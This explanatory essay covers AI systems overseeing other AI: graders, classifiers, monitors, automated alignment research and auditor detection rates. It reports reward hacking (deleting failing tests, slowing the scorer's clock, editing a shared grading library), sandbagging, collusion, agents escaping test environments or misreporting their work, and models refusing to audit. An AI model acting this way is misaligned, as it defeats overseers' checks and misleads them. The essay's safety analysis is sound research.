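# AI oversight of AI systems and the case for universal safety standards

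## What does it mean for AI to oversee AI?

AI oversight of AI means using one AI system to check another or make it safer. The first system is called an AI overseer. It may grade the second system's answers, search it for faults before release, monitor it in use, reconstruct what went wrong after an accident, or research how to build safer systems. People did all of this first and still do much of it. They have begun handing the work to AI mainly because AI systems now act faster, and in far greater volume, than people can review.

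An overseer also needs a safety standard to check an AI system against, meaning a rule the system must satisfy. Standards differ in whom they protect. A universal safety standard would require a minimum level of protection for every affected person, whatever their country, language or group, and whether or not they use the system.

### The jobs of an AI overseer

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a fault in its billing program. A coding agent is a language model that can open files, write code and run commands without a person typing each step. Every run leaves a transcript, which records the instructions the agent received, its actions and their results, and often its written reasoning.

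Before the agent reaches the shop, its developer trains it on thousands of practice repairs, and something has to score each attempt. A simple program can count how many tests the repaired code passes, but it may not detect that the agent deleted the test that failed. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. An AI grader takes in the task, the agent's changes and perhaps a list of criteria, and returns a score. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so if the grader mistakenly gives bad behaviour a high score, the agent can learn that behaviour and repeat it in all its work.

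Before an AI agent is released, an AI auditor reviews transcripts from many test runs and lists the runs that look bad, with reasons. Some of the runs are staged to elicit misbehaviour. For example, the agent might find that a customer database is locked and search for the password. People then consider the auditor's report when they decide whether to release the agent.

Once the shop's agent is at work, an overseer can check each action as it comes. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI developer Anthropic, used to ask its user before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the replacement, a second model called the classifier. The classifier reads each proposed command along with some context, such as whether the destination is public or private, and allows or blocks the command. A separate probe checks the web pages and files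 Claude Code reads for planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

Monitoring can also happen after the fact, when it helps people discover problems sooner but cannot prevent them. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents this way. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor had covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests by staff, triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level.

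Suppose a month of the shop's invoices disappears. An AI investigator receives the logs, the transcripts and the state of the files, and reports what happened, in what order and why. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used an AI model this way in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

Safety research is the most open-ended of these jobs. An AI agent might be given code, computing power and a question, such as how to train coding agents not to delete records they cannot restore. It then produces a set of experiments and possibly a better training method. An agent that proposes, runs and reports such experiments is called an automated alignment researcher. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims its developers and users intend.

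In any of these jobs, what an overseer can do depends on what it can see. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists four things an overseer can examine: a model's internal computations, its written reasoning, its actions in the world, and the messages AI systems send one another. The institute interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature, and concluded that existing methods largely work on today's systems but could stop working in more than twenty ways. For instance, if models came to reason in internal states instead of readable text, the shop's overseer would lose the part of the transcript that explains the agent's actions.

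### Four questions inside the word "trust"

Whether we can trust an AI overseer depends on several questions, and a reassuring answer to one may be weak evidence about the rest.

Competence is the easiest to measure. Its two measures are the detection rate (the share of bad cases that the overseer flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags). Anthropic tested the detection rate with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked through a coding session in which the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People also tired, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

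The gap is large, but some of it may come from the set-up, since the testers had no code of their own at risk and Anthropic was testing its own product. Real users approve 97% of requests, which suggests they are hardly more vigilant. More fundamentally, every planted command was dangerous, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Detection also depends on who writes the test. When the safety firm Apollo Research built attacks to target the classifier's weak points, the classifier initially missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

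An overseer might detect a fault and dishonestly leave it out of its report. This worry has some basis, because NVIDIA (2026) noted that some of the agents that recently broke out of their test environments had misreported what they did, and developers build overseers from the same general kind of model. An ordinary accuracy test can't rule out this problem, since a system could report truthfully on routine test cases and still slant its report when the truth would lead to its own retraining or another system's.

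A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. When both fail on the same cases more often than chance would produce, their errors are correlated, and the second adds less than expected from its own score. In Anthropic's counts, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through. If the testers' errors were independent of the classifier's, the testers should have stopped 13.6% of those, or about 16, but they stopped 6. Apparently the commands that got past the model were also harder for people to spot. Two models trained by one company on similar material could easily miss more of the same problems than a model and a person do.

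The same problem applies to another of Anthropic's results. The company had a model re-grade real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the harms that remain in auto mode are the ones the classifier missed. A grading model with similar blind spots would tend to miss them too, which would make auto mode look safer than it is.

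The final question is whether anyone is accountable for the overseer's mistakes. *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) describes a hypothetical bank whose loan program rejects a disproportionate number of African American applicants, even though the bank had stipulated that the program must not use race or a proxy for it, such as zip code. The article proposes using a second AI program to find out whether the programmers ignored the instruction or the loan program learned from the data that race was a useful shortcut. Even if the second program answered perfectly, a court would still have to decide who pays. The shop with the missing invoices has the same problem, because the agent's developer, the overseer's supplier and the manager who switched off manual approval could each be responsible. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves,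 which keeps a person accountable for the most serious decisions.

### The parts of a safety standard

A usable safety standard states which systems it covers, what requirements they must meet, how to measure whether they meet them, and what happens if they fail. Coverage often begins once a system can do a particular thing.

A hypothetical standard for the shop could cover any agent that can delete customer records and require an overseer to check every deletion before it happens. To test this, an outside tester tries 1,000 dangerous commands that the supplier has never seen, and the overseer must stop at least 950. If it stops fewer, the agent loses the power to delete until the overseer passes. The test prevents the supplier from simply declaring that it complies, and the penalty makes the standard binding.

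Even this small rule is incomplete. An overseer that blocks every command would pass, so the rule also needs a limit on false positives. Somebody also has to write the 1,000 commands. If they all come with instructions in English and threaten the shop's files, passing is little evidence of how well the overseer would handle instructions in Portuguese or commands that harm the shop's customers.

### From "AI guardians" to September 2026

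The idea of using AI to oversee AI predates today's language models. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), Etzioni and Etzioni called on researchers to build "AI Guardians". They argued that human inspectors could not keep up with AI systems, because these systems keep learning after launch and so drift from their original instructions, are opaque to people, and make many choices on their own.

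Their guardians had distinct roles. An interrogator would find out why a company's drones kept crashing. An auditor would review a program's treatment advice for intensive care patients. A monitor would watch a self-driving car in case the car learned from surrounding traffic that speeding is normal. An enforcer would warn a military contractor about its weak cyber defences and, if the contractor ignored the warnings, alert its clients or suspend its clearance. These roles match what AI overseers do now fairly closely, though they don't include safety research or grading during training.

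The two articles differ on how intelligent a guardian has to be. The magazine piece compares a guardian to a household circuit breaker, which is reliable despite being far simpler than the electrical system it protects. *Keeping AI Legal* expects guardians to grow smarter as the programs they oversee improve. It also credits them with having "no motives or interests of their own", which sets aside the question of whether they are honest. Etzioni and Etzioni admitted that they had no new answer to who guards the guardians, and fell back on an off-switch controlled by humans.

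In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* extended the idea from using AI to enforce safety rules to using it to work out how to make systems safe. It assumed that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI therefore planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and gave itself four years. AI systems would help evaluate other AI systems where people found this difficult, an approach known as scalable oversight. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the models. As a final test, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and check whether its methods caught them.

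By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had taken problematic steps, such as escaping test environments or trying to get around monitors, according to people who spoke to the news site Axios. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026), published by Axios on 29 September, reported that executives and researchers saw more AI as the surest remedy. They wanted it to help write guardrails, investigate and stop rogue agents, secure systems and build safer training environments.

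The chipmaker Nvidia had announced its Open Agent Safety Platform the day before. One part, OpenShell, runs an agent inside a sealed-off environment and enforces the user's rules about what the agent may reach. The other part, Sentry, runs on a separate processor that sits on the only path between the agent and the model behind it. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026), an executive told reporters that Sentry could isolate a suspicious agent within milliseconds and that the platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face. This is a supplier's judgement, made in hindsight. Much of the platform enforces fixed rules without any AI judgement, which makes it closer to the Etzionis' circuit breaker than to an AI investigator. Running Sentry on separate hardware makes it harder for an agent to tamper with, but does not improve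 the rules.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in this answer. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"*, pointed out that AI that monitors other AI needs its own chips, including the kind Nvidia sells. This is a reason to want evidence from people who don't sell the hardware, though it doesn't make the approach wrong.

### Where the overseer meets the standard

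Bomey and Sabin say the remedy they reported still requires people to set the priorities and goals. In Claude Code, for example, Anthropic lets each organisation tell the classifier which code repositories, storage locations and web domains to trust, so that routine work isn't interrupted. If the shop puts an advertising partner's storage on its trusted list and the agent copies customers' home addresses there, the classifier may well allow the transfer. It would be applying the list correctly, even though the customers had no say in what was on it.

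The share of harms that oversight stops is roughly the share that the standard covers multiplied by the share of covered harms that the overseer catches. If an overseer catches 89% of violations and the standard covers half of the harms that a group of people faces, oversight stops about 45% of those harms. It stops none of the harms to people whom the standard leaves out altogether, however good the overseer is. If the standard covered every harm but its enforcers were as inattentive as Anthropic's human testers, oversight would stop only 13.6% of them.

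## Why give safety work to AI at all?

People who want AI to do safety work usually argue that there is too much for humans to read, that capability research (work that makes AI systems more powerful) is speeding up, that experts are scarce, and that checking work is easier than producing it. A person can accept some of these arguments and reject others. Someone who accepts only the first, for example, would let AI read transcripts but not decide whether a new system is safe.

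### Too much to read

The argument from volume assumes that unread transcripts contain problems worth finding, and that an imperfect AI reader will find more of them than the available people would. OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of coding runs in five months. Reading ten million transcripts at one minute each would take 200 people working full time for those five months, which a large company could afford. But a coding run can take much longer to follow, and reading thirty million at ten minutes each would take about 6,000 people. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's model Claude was already doing most of the transcript reading in its alignment research.

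People could read a random sample of runs instead, which works well for estimating how often a common fault occurs but badly for finding rare disasters. If one run in a million does serious damage, a sample of 10,000 runs has about a 1% chance of including such a run.

When an AI flags suspicious transcripts, a person can check a thousand alerts and discard the false ones, but nobody reads the millions of transcripts that raised no alert. The AI's misses therefore go unnoticed unless testers plant bad cases and count how many get through. Volume is a good reason to have AI filter transcripts before people read them, but a weaker reason to have AI produce the research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a safety judgement rests on a much larger body of AI-written studies, reviewers are more likely to miss connections between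 them.

### Keeping up with capability research

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a researcher now at Anthropic, describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems. In the other, AI systems that people can already use safely help make the next ones safe, judge how dangerous they are, or slow their development. Carlsmith worries that fast AI labour will drive the first loop while the second is delayed by its reliance on human labour. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) puts the number of full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risks at only about 600 in 2025.

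How much AI can speed up safety researchers depends on how much work it leaves for them. In AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike talked about automating 99% or 99.9% of research tasks. If human time is the bottleneck and AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *f*). Automating 90% of the work allows up to a tenfold increase, 99% a hundredfold increase, and 99.9% a thousandfold increase. A few tasks that are hard to automate can therefore limit the overall speedup.

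The same formula applies to capability research, which may be easier to automate. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's work, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, points out that capability researchers can ultimately judge their work by revenue or chip production, and can try again after a failure. Alignment researchers have to rely on human judgement, which may be faulty, and may not get a second try. If AI did 99% of capability research and 90% of safety research, capability research could speed up ten times as much as safety research. Delegating safety work to AI would still be better than leaving it to people, but safety research wouldn't keep pace with capability research.

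The speed argument also assumes that nobody slows capability research down. Carlsmith thinks restraint would be extremely valuable even if automated safety research works, but he doubts that the world will manage a long pause. Someone who thinks a long pause is more likely has less reason to rush to give safety work to AI.

### Turning money into research

Leike wrote in 2022 that automation would relieve the shortage of talent, because organisations could then turn computing power, and therefore money, into alignment progress. (Buteau's *Lessons from Jan Leike* collects this and similar remarks.) In an informal poll around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools, which have improved since.

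But the argument holds only if more computing power can improve safety. Marius Hobbhahn, in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), asks which safety method could use a billion dollars' worth of computing to produce a predictable gain. Developers can predict gains from pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, because more computing there has reliably produced more capable models. In safety research, however, running more experiments may only give scarce experts more results to judge.

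### Is checking easier than doing?

Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. The other arguments for giving safety work to AI depend on this one, because cheap, fast and plentiful research by AI is of little use if nobody can tell whether it is good. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a large code base with subtle bugs. People are bad at finding such bugs, but if a second model points to a suspicious line, a person can confirm the fault much more easily than they could have found it.

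It is unclear how far the example generalises. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* shows that checking an answer is easier than producing one for some tasks but not others. A finished sudoku takes moments to check, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and a diet that can be proposed in a sentence takes years to test. Wei adds that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, can make checking easier. He also says that AI learns most readily where people agree on what a good answer is and can score many answers quickly, reliably and on a scale rather than only as right or wrong.

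*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, by John Wentworth, traces the intuition that checking work is easier than producing it to computer scientists' habit of thinking about NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Examples from that class always make checking look easy because the class is defined that way. Outside it, checking can be harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will. A defender of delegating safety work to AI can reply that reviewers needn't judge every possible proposal. They can reject whatever they don't understand and ask for something clearer, though they would lose some good ideas this way.

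The reply works only if reviewers notice when they have been misled. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 safety proposals, of which 50 are sound, and reviewers accept all the sound ones and 10% of the others. They will have accepted 145 proposals, 95 of them unsound. Training the system on the reviewers' approval can make this worse, because it rewards whatever gets past them. Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure, and expect the surviving errors to be the ones people are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the system is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

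They also expect mistakes that no human colleague would make. An AI doing research might test a model for scheming with a file named "scheming_test", which would reveal the test to the model. A reviewer could fix this in seconds, but might not think to look for it.

The hardest cases are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Later experiments and theory exposed the mistake. Alignment researchers can't safely rely on this kind of correction, because an overconfident safety judgement may not be exposed until a dangerous system is released.

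### Carlsmith's order of work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith tries to get around the difficulty by proposing to first automate the research that is easier to check. The goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term from Leike (2022). Carlsmith uses it to mean AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This AI doesn't have to be a superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and people can keep supervising it.

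The argument for building an alignment MVP is that it is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence on their own, they could also build the MVP and have it help with the rest. They might also be able to build the MVP but need its help to go further. This is a good argument that the MVP route is open whenever the humans-only route is, but it doesn't show that people would notice if they had gone wrong along the way.

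To decide what to automate first, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work, which he calls "number go up", has a measurable score, such as how often a model hacks its rewards. Much alignment research resembles ordinary empirical science. For example, when researchers found that training a model on insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways, others could ask whether the experiment was sound and test rival explanations. Conceptual research, such as devising an overall safety strategy or describing a threat that doesn't exist yet, can't be tested this way before people have to rely on it. Relativity would not count as conceptual in this sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

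Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical work, and would then use much of that automated work to improve how people check conceptual work. For instance, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI helps people find them.

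People can also judge a piece of work by the process that produced it. Carlsmith compares this to a police investigator hearing an alibi. Rich, consistent detail is persuasive from an ordinary suspect, who probably couldn't invent it, but nearly worthless from a suspect who could. Similarly, a convincing research paper is better evidence if people know something about how its author behaves when nobody can check the work.

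The weak point is the final step, where somebody has to combine many different results into an estimate of how likely the new system is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment, and Carlsmith accepts that producing it is partly a conceptual task. It can be badly wrong even when every study behind it is correct. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. Now suppose all three also assume that the model can't tell it is being tested, and there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false and every test fails. The chance of missing the danger rises to about 5%, some fifty times higher.

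Leike is more hopeful because he thinks people will still be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does. *Alignment is not solved* reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite much of 2025's scalable oversight research going into them, but suggests that models could compensate by trying many ideas, filtering the findings and repeatedly replicating the most interesting ones. Replication removes chance errors but does much less about a mistake that every copy of the model makes. A reader's comment on the essay adds that small judgements are involved throughout research, even in choosing which results to plot, so people can't isolate and check them separately.

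### Starting early

Hobbhahn argues for automating safety work now, even if AI isn't ready to do all of it. He distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI carries out procedures that people designed, from research automation, in which AI also comes up with the ideas. In April 2025 he thought many pipelines were ready to automate but was much more sceptical about automating research. By January 2026 Leike was reporting that Claude wrote almost all of the research code at Anthropic and could run standard experiments mostly by itself, so the range of work AI can do has grown quickly.

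Preparation takes time that a better model won't necessarily save. Companies have to change their habits, secure their hardware and reserve computing power. Hobbhahn would also like developers to have tests ready when a new model arrives, so they can check whether it colludes with other models or sandbags (deliberately performs below its ability on a test) before adding it to a monitoring system. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, of what might be lost to delay. Even on optimistic assumptions, with AI multiplying the pace of work threefold for one year and tenfold for the next, integration delays and other difficulties might remove half the benefit, leaving about six extra years' worth of progress.

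The same article suggests that, even if the machinery is built early, some labour-intensive projects should wait until agents can carry them out from a detailed plan.

Hobbhahn also warns against building a human-level AI researcher and just asking it to "solve alignment". Its developers would need a reason to trust it before giving it so much power. The request is also too vague to specify what they want, and they might be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one unless they had already worked out how to judge it. Hobbhahn proposes that people write well-defined projects and measures of success in advance. Carlsmith raises the political concern that companies could use the promise of AI-made safety to excuse dangerous development, or become complacent about the work humans still need to do.

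### Drexler's division of labour

Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that people don't need to find one AI they can trust, because large tasks can be split up, as they are in human organisations. For example, to find a better way of training the shop's coding agent, several models would compete to propose methods and criticise each other's proposals. People would choose among the proposals, with advice from other competing systems. Specialised agents would then carry out the plan in small steps, while separate systems monitored the work and reported to people.

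*High-level hopes for AI alignment* illustrates a similar idea with an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company. The child can't judge the candidates directly, but might get them to criticise one another and then check only basic facts.

The obvious danger is that the systems collude. Drexler replies that collusion is easiest among a few similar actors that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. A single defector also ruins any plot that needs everyone's silence. Designers can make collusion harder by using many different systems, limiting communication between them, making their decisions one-off and rewarding them for exposing a rival's deception.

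Somebody has to maintain Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion. Agents that share files, keep long memories and work together for days are more useful for many jobs, but they meet fewer of those conditions. Real variety among systems may be hard to achieve when a few companies train the leading models on overlapping data. Systems can also fail together without colluding. Rewarding critics for exposing errors doesn't help with an error none of them can detect, so the proposal needs systems that differ in what they know and how they reason, as well as in their goals.

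Having several critics review a plan also leaves people with a difficult choice. Suppose ten independent critics each object wrongly to 5% of sound plans. About 40% of sound plans will then draw at least one false objection. If one objection is enough to block a plan, many sound plans will be rejected. Otherwise, people have to decide which critic is right. Drexler's scheme can make that decision easier, but it still relies on checking work being easier than doing it.

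### Must the overseer be safe first?

Some critics think that giving safety work to AI is circular. Connor Leahy and colleagues (2024), whom Carlsmith quotes, call it an "ordering error" because they think developers have to solve alignment before they can get safe and useful work out of AI. On this view, an AI capable enough to do the important safety work would also be capable enough to sabotage it, so developers could rely only on an AI they already knew to be safe, and establishing that is the work they wanted the AI to do.

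One common answer is to proceed in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that each generation of AI need only align a slightly more capable successor. This makes each step easier but doesn't explain how to get the first aligned AI. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine depends entirely on the initial agent not scheming. Small risks also add up over many handovers. If each has an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance that ten in a row all go well is about 60%.

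Carlsmith answers that "safe" can mean different things for different jobs. There may be a "sweet spot", a period in which AI is capable enough to help a great deal but can't disempower humanity given the restrictions on it. Carlsmith isn't sure that this period will exist or last long. Transformer is more doubtful, because the skills that make a model useful also make it dangerous.

The circularity objection does defeat some forms of delegation. It rules out handing an AI the whole alignment problem and accepting its answer because it seems trustworthy. It also rules out letting an AI certify its successor when the only evidence is the judgement of similar AI systems, no matter how many of them agree.

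The objection that people must solve alignment first is much weaker where they can verify the result without knowing anything about the AI's motives. A proof that passes a reliable proof checker is valid whoever wrote it, and a bug is real once a programmer has reproduced it. An AI auditor that reads transcripts nobody would otherwise have read can also help without being trusted, provided people investigate what it flags and don't assume that everything else is safe. An untrustworthy system could still withhold good work, and it needs tight limits on what it can access, but people can deal with both problems before they have solved alignment.

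In open-ended experimental research, people can check the code and rerun the experiments, but they can't easily tell which experiments the AI chose not to run, or whether its interpretation leaves something out. How much of this work to delegate depends on how strong the evidence is that the system isn't scheming, and on how much sabotage reviewers would catch if it were. Alignment researchers told the publication Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is ready for such work, and no agreement on what "good enough" would mean.

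## How much misbehaviour do AI auditors catch?

In tests on transcripts that people had already labelled, the best AI auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless transcripts. An auditor this accurate can help people estimate how common a kind of misbehaviour is, but they can't count on it to find every case. If they run it on millions of transcripts, it will raise more false alarms than they can check.

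### Scores and thresholds

Researchers can measure a detection rate only on transcripts for which they already know the right answer. People therefore first read a set of transcripts and label each one as harmless or as some kind of misbehaviour. Without seeing the labels, the auditor scores how suspicious each transcript is, for example from 0 to 10. The researchers pick a threshold, treat every score at or above it as a flag, and compare the flags with the labels.

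Suppose the online shop has five transcripts in which its coding agent cheated, and the auditor scores them 10, 9, 8, 6 and 3. If the shop flags every transcript that scores 8 or higher, it catches three of the five. Lowering the threshold to 6 catches a fourth, and lowering it to 3 catches them all, but each step is likely to flag more harmless transcripts that look odd. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

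To compare auditors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the chance that an auditor scores a random bad transcript higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect auditor gets 1.

### METR's labelled transcripts

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, was already using AI auditors to look for cheating in its tests, but had no labelled transcripts to check the auditors against. METR's *MALT* (2025) provides 10,919 labelled transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 by hand and judged 1,014 to be harmless. The other 1,676 contained some behaviour of interest. METR presumed that the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts were harmless but estimated that about 6% of those labels were wrong, so it tested auditors only on the reviewed transcripts.

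The reward hacking in the dataset comes from 103 runs in which METR found that a model had cheated without being asked to. One agent, told to speed up a script that gives a model extra training, skipped the training and submitted the original model as the result. METR searched for anomalous scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", with some help from AI classifiers, and then reviewed each run by hand. This search might have missed agents that cheated but got ordinary scores and used no such words. Auditors may do worse on that kind of reward hacking.

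Most of the sandbagging is staged. METR had 32 runs in which models gave up with plenty of resources left, but it found no natural examples of the most severe kinds. It therefore produced 1,505 transcripts by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to misbehave without getting caught, for example by sabotaging a task or imitating a weaker model. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made the auditor's job trivial, so METR had another model edit the mentions out, in one case changing "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task".

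Even after the edit, that is close to a confession. A model that sandbagged on its own initiative might not write anything like it, and its mistakes could look like a weaker model's. METR itself advises against relying on transcripts to catch sandbagging, since people might have to compare a model's results across many tasks to notice it. The 80% detection rate therefore applies to fairly blatant sandbagging that people asked for, and the rate for sandbagging that a model chooses and conceals is unknown.

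METR split each long transcript into chunks, repeated the opening messages in every chunk so that the auditor knew the task, and asked it for a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. The best auditor, GPT-5, had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR also reported detection rates at a false-positive rate of 5%, because its researchers could handle about that many false alarms during an evaluation. At that rate, the best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

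When METR hid the agents' written reasoning, auditors became noticeably worse at spotting sandbagging but stayed about as good at spotting reward hacking. This makes sense because an agent that cheats usually leaves the cheat in its code, while a deliberate error in a formula looks like an honest mistake unless the agent explains it. METR had few reward-hacking runs with visible reasoning, so the reward-hacking result is shaky. Rewriting the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer or in a mixture of languages made little difference.

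Some of the misses were surprising. In one run, an agent told to make a program faster replaced the scorer's clock with one that ran at a thousandth of normal speed. The auditor, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored the transcript 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. Auditors also seldom used the middle of the scale, which limits the benefit of adjusting the threshold. A team that lowers its threshold from 8 to 4 will catch few extra cases if hardly any transcripts score between 4 and 8.

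METR thinks better prompts and more capable models could fix many of these failures. It used one prompt for every auditor and made little effort to improve it.

### The rerun a year later

Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* after METR had relied heavily on AI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They used two of METR's original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, along with the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

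Every auditor caught OpenAI's o3 cheating on a task to write a system for solving programming problems, though subtler cases got past them. The agent noticed that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and it edited the library so that every submission would pass. It wrote in its reasoning that the scorer would now treat every answer as correct.

Newer models may not explain the rise from 87% to nearly all in a year. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports that GPT-5, the same model that did best for METR, caught about 98% of reward hacking. The two studies may have used different transcripts, since METR published only about two-thirds of its dataset, partly to keep models from training on the rest. The full dataset also has only about a hundred examples of reward hacking, so each one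 shifts the detection rate by about a percentage point.

Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to audit the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have persuaded the models, but kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. In practice, a refusal could be worse than a low score. If the shop upgraded its auditor to a model that refused, and its software treated a missing answer as "no flag", its detection rate would fall to zero while its reports showed no misbehaviour.

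MALT's agents were all working on test tasks, so Hall and Thompson added a second dataset focused on risky things that agents did for real users. Real work is harder to label because the same command can be helpful or harmful depending on what the user wanted. Deleting a month of old invoices, for example, might be what a shop had asked for. Hall and Thompson mostly deferred the question of whether a model audits its own company's models fairly.

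AI checkers have improved quickly at some related work. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how many errors models could find in studies that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five out of six, and in July one model found 99% in the part of the test with a single error to find. A careful reader can see an error in a paper or a cheat in a piece of code, but sandbagging may leave no visible trace, which could be why its detection rate has barely changed since METR's original test.

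Some auditors can question a model as well as read its transcripts. In 2025 Anthropic asked an AI investigator to work out the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret, a challenge Anthropic had previously set for human teams. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the investigator succeeded 42% of the time. Anthropic has since built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour among them, so that researchers can test auditors on more than one case. It trained all of the models not to confess when asked directly.

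### Why most of the flags can be wrong

Even a 5% false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags, because harmless transcripts usually far outnumber bad ones. Suppose the developer of the shop's agent has 100,000 transcripts, of which 1% are bad, and its auditor detects 98% of the bad ones. The auditor flags 980 of the 1,000 bad transcripts, but it also flags 5% of the 99,000 harmless ones, or 4,950. Only about one in six of the 5,930 flags is correct. Nobody plans to read the 94,070 unflagged transcripts, which include the 20 bad ones the auditor missed.

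The rarer the misbehaviour, the worse this gets, even though the auditor is exactly as good as before:

| Share of transcripts that are bad | Bad ones flagged, per 100,000 transcripts | Harmless ones flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 1% | 980 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |

If a person needs ten minutes to check a flag, the developer in the example has almost 1,000 hours of checking to do, or about an hour for each real case. If misbehaviour were ten times rarer, each real case would take nearly nine hours to find. Reviewers may also become less alert over time. Anthropic's paid testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, and a reviewer who has just dismissed five false alarms in a row could easily dismiss the sixth flag too.

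Raising the threshold reduces the work but lets more bad cases through. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of runs, so its false-positive rate at that level was at most about 0.01%. A 5% rate would have produced at least half a million alerts. The MALT results don't show how much misbehaviour an auditor catches with a false-positive rate that low, and METR sees a lot of room for improvement where reviewers can accept very few false positives.

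Another option is to have a second model check the flags before a person does. If it threw out 90% of the false alarms and wrongly threw out 5% of the real cases, reviewers would receive 1,426 flags instead of 5,930, and about two-thirds of those would be real cases. The overall detection rate would drop from 98% to about 93%. The second check can't raise the rate, because it covers only what the first model flagged.

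### Counting misbehaviour without finding all of it

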